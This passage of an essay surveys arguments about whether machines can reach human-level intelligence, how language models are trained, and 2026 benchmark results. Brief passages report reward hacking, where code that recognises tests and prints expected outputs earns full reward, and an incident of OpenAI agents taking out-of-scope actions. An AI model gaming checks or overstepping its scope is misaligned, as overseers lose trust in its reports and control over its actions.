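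Chalmers replies that even if Lucas and Penrose are right about algorithms, their argument rules out ordinary computers but not artificial intelligence. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism, and if that mechanism exploits unusual quantum processes, engineers could in principle build a device that exploits them as well. Chalmers makes the same kind of reply to Hubert Dreyfus, who held that thinking is not a matter of applying rules to symbols. Dreyfus may well be right, but neural networks do not work that way either. It is also unclear why being unable to prove a Gödel sentence, which is a contrived statement, would stop a machine from becoming more intelligent than people, since it might still do better than them at everything else.

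*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the broader claim that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system we would have to model to build it. Its main opponents appeal to the universal approximation theorems and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The theorems show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous relation between inputs and outputs as closely as desired, within a bounded range. The principle holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.

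An intelligent machine would not have to predict what any particular brain will do next, so the fact that models of complex systems drift away from the real thing does not rule one out. Weather models lose track of the actual weather within weeks but still produce realistic storms. Evolution also produced intelligence without a mathematical model of it. The approximation theorems guarantee that a suitable network exists, but they leave open whether any amount of training would find it.

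The most precise objection concerns that gap. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking may be a form of computation. But they claim to have proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning that the work required quickly becomes infeasible as the problem gets bigger. They conclude that any systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

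In their setup, an engineer can draw examples of situations paired with what humans did in them. From these, the engineer must find an algorithm $A$, with a description no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

$$p_A(n) \ge g(n) + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $n$ is the size of the situations, and $p_A(n)$ is the probability that $A$ responds to a randomly drawn one as a human might. The probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random is $g(n)$. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may be small, as long as it does not shrink too quickly as $n$ grows. The claimed impossibility is striking because the engineer only has to do a little better than guessing.

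The proof works by reduction, showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another already known to be hard. In the hard problem, you receive strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. You are also told that either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Under standard assumptions, nobody can tell which is true in a reasonable time once the strings are long. But an engineer with a method for learning human-like behaviour could run it on the labelled strings and check whether the result beats guessing. Since that would solve the hard problem, van Rooij and colleagues infer that no such method exists.

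Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the proof. The labelled strings need not be related to human behaviour, so a method that learns human behaviour might fail on them without any contradiction. The proof applies only to a method that can learn from *any* source of examples that a computer can efficiently sample. Human behaviour is one particular source, and it is highly structured; human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

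To illustrate this, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would also imply that no one can train a network to classify those photographs, even though researchers did so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

A defender might answer that people can carry out algorithms, such as encryption with a secret key, whose results nobody could learn to predict. Guerzhoy replies that people do this on paper, and that learning may become easier if the examples include the intermediate steps. Every learner will fail if the examples leave out the key, but that failure shows nothing interesting about human thought.

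I think the objection fails as a proof, though Guerzhoy does not claim the opposite result. Whether learning works depends on a system's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a bias that suited images. No theorem guarantees that a suitable bias for human thinking exists or that anyone will find it, so the evidence has to come from trying. Language models already predict the next word in human writing far better than chance. That cannot refute a theorem about how the computation required grows with problem size, but it is roughly the kind of success one would not expect from van Rooij and colleagues' argument.

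### Whether the right answers are enough

The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer might give all the right answers without understanding them. In a 1980 thought experiment, he imagined himself in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word. Searle argued that a computer does the same thing when it runs a program, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

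The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room may understand Chinese even if he does not, much as a person understands English though no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and still not understand Chinese. Even if Searle is right, the thought experiment assumes a room that answers as well as a native speaker, so it cannot show that machines will be unable to do so. Chalmers therefore sets it aside by measuring intelligence only by what a system does or is disposed to do. The third premise of the argument from the brain should be read the same way.

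In February 2026 Chen and colleagues, a group of two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist at the University of California San Diego, applied the behavioural standard to existing language models in *Nature*. They pointed out that we infer other people's understanding from their conversation and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. If we judge machines the same way, they argued, some already have general intelligence.

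Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. GPT-4.5 showed these in a 2025 Turing test, where judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. The second level is olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues placed the best models at the second level and noted that we do not demand the third from people.

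They also argued that several supposed grounds for denying that models have general intelligence would apply to humans as well. Models confidently state falsehoods, but people have false memories too. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn can play as well as one who took a single year. They are right that errors and slow learning do not rule out general intelligence, though this alone does not show that the models have it.

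Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argued in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that intelligence cannot be inferred from behaviour. A big enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible conversation, would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. This shows that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence. But no one could build the table, because there are about $10^{1431}$ ways to fill 1,000 characters with letters and spaces, and only about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. A machine that fits in a building and answers new questions must be working the answers out somehow. Maudlin called the table's size irrelevant, since language models are proof that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being so large. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what he needed to show.

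Maudlin's other argument is better. A glance is enough to tell that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if you learned that people had put a lot of effort into making imitation fruit. Similarly, good answers from a person are strong evidence of intelligence because we know a lot about how people come to give them. A person who passes a medical exam can almost certainly also remember a conversation from the day before, but we can't assume the same of a model. This is a strong case for testing machines more widely than we test people, but it doesn't show that no amount of testing could be enough.

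In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we can explain what language models do without calling them intelligent, because engineers built them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). We have no such alternative explanation for human behaviour, he argues, because nobody fully understands how the mind produces it. He would accept a claim of AGI only if the known mechanism could not fully explain a system's behaviour.

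That standard is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons, people would fail it without becoming any less intelligent. Knowing what a system was trained to do is also different from knowing how it does it. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but that tells us very little about how anyone proves a theorem. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci does establish, as Maudlin had said, that we start with different background knowledge about the two cases.

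Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, suggested that general intelligence requires an ability the models lack, that of forming new goals in response to new situations and pursuing them flexibly. Chen and colleagues had conceded that even agents usually act only when a user starts a task, but compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while speaking only when consulted. Conner found this argument far too hasty. The disagreement is partly about how to define intelligence, since some definitions exclude a system that only answers questions. It matters less to whether a machine could match human intelligence, because developers can connect a model to a program that gives it standing goals and lets it choose the steps.

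AI's lack of a body raises a similar problem. Chen and colleagues replied that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his mind. Hawking is a weak example because he had a body and moved around in it when he was young. Another commenter, Daniel Story, pointed out a worse problem. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but call it a bias against machines when critics include tasks that involve movement. They can exclude those tasks, but then their conclusion covers a narrower range of abilities than their definition suggests.

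The critics' best evidence comes from outside familiar tests. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models still gave confident verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on behaviour. I think it supports relying on behaviour, because the people and the models did behave differently, and a test that looked only at the final ratings had missed the difference.

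Legal scholars have noticed something similar, according to a comment by Brian Leiter on Leiter Reports. Language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, apparently because they learn from written opinions, and judges do not write down everything that influences their decisions. Some commenters there saw a deeper limit, that the models can only interpolate between examples they have seen. Another replied that interpolation is hard to define, because a text has so many features that almost any new text falls outside the range of the training examples in some respect.

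So the dispute does not rule out a machine as intelligent as a human, and Vannacci says outright that AGI may be possible in principle. The blog post *Turing cycles* is probably right that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities, and that today's AI has reached it in one sense but not in another.

### Intelligence without consciousness

Much of the controversy over whether intelligence can be engineered is about a separate question, whether machines can be conscious. Consciousness is having experiences, such as tasting coffee or being in pain. Most definitions of intelligence concern what a system can achieve or learn to do. A system can have one with little or none of the other. A newborn baby in pain is presumably conscious but can solve almost no problems. The best chess programs can beat any grandmaster, but few people think they enjoy winning.

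Searle's room is best read as an argument about whether a machine understands what it is doing. If he is right, a machine could produce a proof or a new drug without understanding either, but the proof would still be valid and the drug would still work. Chalmers believes that a system with the same computational structure as a brain would have a mind in the full sense, but he also says that machines with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

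Consciousness could affect whether machines overtake humans if some problems require a conscious mind. Unconscious machines would then keep failing at those problems, and tests would reveal the failures. People can therefore compare humans and machines by their results without first settling what, if anything, the machines experience. Whether a machine has experiences matters a great deal for its moral status, meaning whether its interests count in their own right, but a machine could surpass humans at problem-solving without having any interests.

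## How current AI systems acquire their abilities, and what the method lacks

Nobody writes a language model's abilities into it by hand. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls AI "grown more than designed", because it comes mostly from repeating one simple optimisation step with enormous computing power. Developers train a network to predict text and have it practise on problems whose answers a program can check. They then give it time to reason and connect it to tools and to copies of itself.

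### Predicting text

Developers train the network on web pages, books, computer code and any other text they can collect, split into tokens. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. For each of the network's adjustable values, called parameters, it calculates the tiny change that would have made that token more probable. It then makes all the changes at once and moves on to the next batch of text.

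Predicting the next word is a narrow objective, but a network has to learn much else to do it well. It needs facts to predict the word after "The capital of Australia is", and it can predict the last line of a worked exercise more easily if it can do the exercise. In 2020, as *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts, researchers showed that a large model could also perform a new task after being given a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters.

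At this stage the model predicts text but is not yet an assistant. If someone types in a question, it may continue with four more questions, as an exam paper would. If most writers make the same mistake, the correct prediction is to repeat it. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings from people who compare its replies. Pachocki describes training on human ratings as key to the early AI assistants.

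### What more computing power buys

Developers measure how well a model predicts by its loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. A DeepMind team trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted their losses with a formula now known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

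$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The term with $N$ is the extra loss from a finite model, and the term with $D$ is the extra loss from finite text. The constants $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must trade model size against the amount of text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the two exponents are nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant, at about 20.

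For one large collection of web text, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted values equivalent to $E = 1.87$, $A = 521$, $B = 1488$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.353$. With the best split between size and text, the formula gives these results:

| Training operations | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above $E$ | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
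| $5.76 \times 10^{21}$ | 7 billion | 137 billion | 0.351 | 2.220 | 10.9% |
| $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ | 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 0.156 | 2.025 | 13.2% |
| $5.76 \times 10^{25}$ | 700 billion | 13.7 trillion | 0.069 | 1.938 | 14.4% |

The last column is $e^{-L}$, a geometric mean, and no model could get it above 15.4 per cent on this text. Every hundredfold increase in computing removes about 56 per cent of the remaining loss above $E$, so the returns are predictable but diminishing. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.195 and the next by only 0.087. Even the amount of computing in the middle row would take a single H100 chip 18 years at full speed.

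DeepMind tested the law against Gopher, a model it had trained with the middle row's budget. The team predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on four times as much text, would have used that budget better. They built that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. The law's exact coefficients are less certain. For the same budget, the original formula, fitted to a different collection of text, recommended 40 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found that this fit also disagreed with the team's other two methods. Developers often ignore the recommended ratio. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it minimises loss for a given training budget, whereas a smaller model trained on extra text is cheaper to run afterwards.

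The law predicts loss but not which abilities will appear. If a model must get all ten steps of a problem right and gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent per step it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. Steady improvement at prediction can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a skill. The loss is also an average over all tokens, most of them routine, so a tiny improvement may reflect the difference between a valid proof and a merely plausible one. On some tasks, larger models do worse. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

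### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning adjusts the same parameters toward a different target. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a coding task with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, including its reasoning, and the program grades them. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning, and the model can find methods that no human has written down, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go.

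OpenAI had its first convincing results with this kind of training in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. Models trained this way, known as reasoning models, work through a problem in writing before they answer. They try an approach, check it and go back when it fails.

The method depends heavily on what the model can already do. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce, so training on text prediction must first produce a model that succeeds at least occasionally. The checker also rewards anything that passes, so a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected outputs earns the same reward as one that works. Pachocki warns that enough training on very hard objectives can teach a model to bend its reasoning toward whatever achieves the goal.

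### Longer reasoning, tools and teams

After training, a developer can improve a model's answers further without changing its parameters, by having it do more computation on each problem. Every token that a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model that writes ten pages of working does far more computation than one that answers at once. It can also solve the problem many times and pick the most common answer. This helps most when a problem splits into steps that the model can check, and less when an early mistake goes unnoticed and later steps depend on it. Whatever the model works out also tends to be lost, because the extra computation usually leaves the system unchanged after the query (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, *Continual Learning in Transition*, 2026).

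An agent combines a model with a harness, the software that carries out the model's actions and returns the results to it. A model that is unreliable at long division can write a program to do it, and if it guesses a file's location wrongly, it can use the error message to correct itself. The harness can also start many copies of the model, divide a project among them and have one copy assemble the results. This makes large projects faster, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy is less likely to catch an error than a colleague with a different education.

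People still have to step in on long tasks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Its researchers also handed very little high-level planning to the agents.

### How this differs from the route Whitesides expected

Whitesides thought a mind might emerge in the web. The web did become complex and densely connected, but it had no training procedure, which would compare its output with a target and adjust its connections to reduce the error. It mattered instead as a written record, because developers trained AI systems on the explanations, arguments and computer code that people had posted there for one another.

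Whitesides was closer to the truth about emergence, which he defined as the appearance of properties that we cannot predict from a system's individual components. A developer who knows a model's size, training text and expected loss still cannot list what it will be able to do. Whitesides also wondered what would happen when people connected many programs that each did a local job well, and teams of agents are an early example of this.

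A finished model, however, cannot modify itself through experience. Its parameters normally stay fixed from its release until the developer trains a new version.

### Learning and remembering after training

The obvious remedy, continuing to train the model as people use it, can cause catastrophic forgetting, a problem researchers described in 1989. A network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so changes that help it learn new material can damage what it learned before. *CLaaS* (2026), which presents a way to update models from feedback during use, cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as models grow. Hou and colleagues describe that evidence only as a trend among models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, so it is a weak basis for conclusions about the largest models.

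Other results suggest that researchers are reducing forgetting. In one experiment that Hou and colleagues review, models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned from new collections of text with almost no forgetting, mainly because the researchers mixed in a little of the old text. Reinforcement learning also causes less forgetting than training on examples from other sources, because a model that learns from its own attempts stays closer to its existing behaviour.

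Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of small models to find where the forgetting happens. Most of it was in the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new text. Output embeddings are the numbers a model uses to score each token as a candidate for the next one. A one-line change to the training procedure, which used none of the old text, removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting in all seven settings where training was stable. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to frontier systems, but it suggests that much of the damage has a specific, treatable cause.

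Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, believes forgetting is "totally curable" and language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so he has a commercial interest in both claims.

Most developers have put long-term memory outside the network. The harness saves notes and past work, then adds the relevant ones to the model's input later. This partly makes up for the weakness in memory storage, for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero. But the model itself still can't form new long-term memories, much like the amnesia patient Henry Molaison, and has to rely on the saved notes.

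*Continual Learning Exam* tests how well the diary works. It has 120 series of professional assignments, each with five levels that build on earlier ones. With the parameters frozen, the best system, Claude Code running the model Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of the series. Telling the systems what they had got wrong and letting them try again raised the pass rate by a median of only 5.3 percentage points. These figures reflect more than memory, because a system that remembers everything may still fail a hard assignment, and a system that fails one level cannot attempt the later ones.

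*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) separates learning from prior ability by running each system with and without access to its earlier experience. It measures the improvement as a share of the largest one possible. A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it gains 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent. The best result was 25.4 per cent, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in its input. The same model gained 18.2 per cent when it kept notes instead, and ACE, an expensive purpose-built memory system, gained 8.6 per cent.

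The systems can store any number of notes on disk, but they are bad at deciding which notes are worth keeping and when a note no longer applies. Keeping the entire history avoids these decisions, but only until the history becomes too long for the model's input. Neither benchmark gives evidence of a fixed limit, and developers can improve the harness separately from the model, so memory also looks like a problem they are reducing.

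### Learning from few examples

A person reading 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 20,000 years to get through the 1.37 trillion tokens in the table's middle row. Developers use so much text because, under the scaling law's exponent of 0.353, each halving of the loss that comes from limited text takes about seven times as much text. Developers are also running short of new text, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a formula for training that goes over the same text more than once.

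A trained model needs far fewer examples, often just two or three in its input, as long as the new task resembles something in its training. Asawa and colleagues designed their tasks to remove that advantage. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. Learning these conventions once should make every later question easier. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so the agent has to discard part of what it has learned. Agents across the benchmark commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback.

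Of all the gaps, this one looks most like a limit of the method, or at least of learning by prediction. Still, developers can often get around it by collecting or generating more examples.

### Work that is hard to grade

Reinforcement learning requires a way to grade a model's output, but many valuable kinds of work have no set of correct answers to grade against. Pachocki concedes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. That helps explain why models became so strong at mathematics and programming.

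One way around this is to split a vague judgement into specific ones. In *Continual Learning Exam*, professionals broke good work in 89 roles into 16,125 criteria, each with a definite expected outcome that an AI grader can look for. *Continual Learning Exam* suggests using the same material to train models. This should work for a financial report, because an expert can say beforehand what it must contain. It is much less useful for choosing a research programme, because nobody can list the signs of a good choice in advance and the result may take ten years to arrive.

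AI graders can also miss the purpose of a rule. Developers already use them to reward behaviour that fits a written set of principles. Pachocki says this works well in the average case but depends on the situations covered in training. In an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and contrary to the spirit of their training.

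So this gap is partly a limit of the method. Better grading keeps expanding what AI systems can learn, but a system trained on grades has no direct way to learn a quality that its graders cannot recognise.

### Physical skill

Hendrycks and colleagues left physical skill out of their definition of AGI because they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors and muscles. Robotics researchers tend to think mind and body are harder to separate. A report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge that everyone shares, and that passively watching video does not teach a system how to act. A robot can test cause and effect by pushing a cup and observing what happens.

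That makes experience hard to gather. Systems that learn by prediction could use the text already on the web, and a program can check a million calculations quickly, but a robot has to make its attempts in real time with parts that break. Researchers therefore run many of the trials in simulation, but real floors and cups differ slightly from the simulated ones. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes one response, by Ying Wang, Yann LeCun and others. Their world model, a network that predicts what will happen in the robot's surroundings, adapts during planning if an object is lighter than expected or the lighting changes.

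AAAI's panel judged in 2025 that nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. It saw no intrinsic obstacle to building one and thought some or even most of the components might already exist. The NYU work addresses one of the difficulties, which fits the view that researchers are reducing this problem, though more slowly than the others because data are so scarce.

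### The 2025 survey of AI researchers

The same AAAI report, published in March 2025, included a survey in which 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The survey had 475 participants, 67 per cent of them from universities, and accompanied the work of 24 experienced researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, likewise told AFP in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025) that scaling up language models would not be enough for human-level AI.

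The panel's researchers explained their doubts by saying that systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and had no structured memory of events. Planning has improved most. Agents now complete tasks that take hours, and AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, although OpenAI's staff still do most of the high-level planning. The benchmarks from 2026 show that learning and memory remain weaknesses, even if harnesses now partly make up for them.

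More than 60 per cent of the survey's respondents also thought that a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, that is, based on explicit rules and logic. This prediction now looks wrong, because the systems that have since made the largest advances in reasoning are neural networks. These networks do write and run programs, which is arguably a symbolic component, but few people would call it half of the system.

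The 76 per cent figure is harder to judge, because it depends on what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models had only just reached the public when the panel was working, and a respondent could have counted them as either more scaling or something new. Pachocki regards the new algorithms since about 2017 largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling, and now expects AI to increasingly drive its own development. A sceptic could cite the same algorithms as evidence that scale alone was not enough. If a future system learns continuously and reaches AGI, the two sides could agree on what happened and still disagree about who was right in 2025.

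## Where machines lead and where people still do

Results from late 2026 largely fit how developers train AI systems. Machines outperform people most in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. They still trail professionals at freelance projects and researchers at judging ideas. Nobody has shown that they come close to an ordinary adult across a broad range of physical work.

### Mathematics

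In February 2026, Smith could cite the olympiad medals AI systems had won. Olympiad problems are hard, but they have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours. By the end of the year, AI systems had answered questions that professional mathematicians had been unable to resolve for generations.

One of these questions concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

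$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered \$1 million for determining whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The force has to be smooth too, according to Quanta Magazine, because mathematicians had sometimes used irregular forces to make fluids behave oddly.

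On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that under some smooth force the fluid's speed becomes infinite. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had been solved before. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on a rival proof, announced a stronger result, in which the flow breaks down with no outside force.

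The same day, Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. The positions of those zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the standard formula for the number of primes below $10^{24}$ is off by at most about 2 trillion, out of about 18 billion trillion.

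Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof Alpöge released is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The proof is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The day after its release, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed all the steps.

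These are individual successes, and companies rarely announce the problems their systems failed to solve. A benchmark instead measures performance on a fixed set of problems. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, covers so many specialties that probably no single mathematician could solve most of its problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score as 98 per cent in September 2026.

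Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that a program can check, so the benchmark leaves out much of what mathematicians do, such as deciding which questions are worth asking and explaining why a result holds. A person also took part in the Riemann proof, although *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Explanation was the weakest part of that project. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

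### Unfamiliar puzzles

A model can learn mathematics from an enormous written literature. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzles, removes that help by using games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions. The player has to work out by experiment what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning. To score 100 per cent, a system must finish every level in no more actions than people take when they play the game for the first time.

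People can solve all of the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Presumably each game was solved by some of the people tested, since it would be surprising if everyone had solved all of them.

The best verified score was 0.51 per cent when the test launched in March 2026. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1 per cent later that spring. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 per cent in July. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9 per cent on an adapted setup that also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize found that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

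*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives more recent scores. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, got 100 per cent on the adapted setup and 70.3 on the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 97.5 and 49.8. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2 per cent.

The adapted score is better for comparing models with people. A person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, but the standard setup discards the model's earlier reasoning except for what is in its notes. The standard score is more useful for ranking companies' models, because they all run under the same conditions.

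The games are also small, nothing moves until the player does, and every level has a solution. The score counts actions but not the cost of choosing them. GPT-6 Astra used about \$19,000 of computing to score 99.9 per cent, probably far more than it would cost to pay people to play.

Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards and trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the puzzles. That is about twice the score of the better GPT-5 variant, although the two may not have faced the same puzzles. A model that small cannot have anything like GPT-5's breadth, so a good puzzle score does not establish general ability. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called that model's result impressive but expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

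### Paid work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on tasks of that kind, using real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

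This is a very large improvement in thirteen months, but the professional still did better on almost three projects in five. GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21 per cent, even though it had nearly perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and on the adapted version of ARC-AGI-3. A freelance project can fail for many reasons that have little to do with difficulty, such as a file that doesn't open in the client's software or a drawing in which one part contradicts another.

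The index covers work that a client can describe in a brief and receive as files. Most jobs also include things that nobody writes into a brief, such as noticing that a customer is unhappy or remembering why a colleague rejected the same idea last year. An agent could therefore do well on the index and still be a poor employee. A low score can also understate how useful an agent is, since one that fails to finish a project may still save a professional most of the work.

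At least one leading model still has trouble understanding what people want. OpenAI said in September that GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessors at grasping users' intentions. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that its successor, Astra 6.2, could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user had asked for. Most of the feedback Mowshowitz collected was negative, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more to do to make its models pleasant to work with. Users' impressions are less precise than test scores, but these concern an ability that scores easily miss.

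### Research judgement

Researchers have to decide which ideas to pursue before anyone knows the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models make this judgement, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model had to pick the better proposal in each pair, and its answer counted as correct if it matched the experts' label. The best model scored 60 per cent in August 2026, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human experts.

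With only 92 pairs, chance matters a good deal. The standard error of the model's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{92}} \approx 0.051$$

so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent. That range includes guessing but excludes the human estimate, if we treat the 77 per cent as exact. Later models have not closed the gap. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models came out near chance and one below it.

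GPT-6.2 Astra nevertheless leads a different test of research taste, TasteVal. Mowshowitz says that TasteVal may measure experimental design rather than research taste, and that some answers may have leaked to the model. If the test does measure experimental design, the two results are compatible, because designing a good experiment for a given question is a much better-defined task than deciding whether the question is worth asking.

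TASTE covers one young field in which experts often disagree. It provides little evidence about whether a model could pick promising projects in chemistry, where the literature is older and people know the outcomes of many more old ideas.

### Physical work

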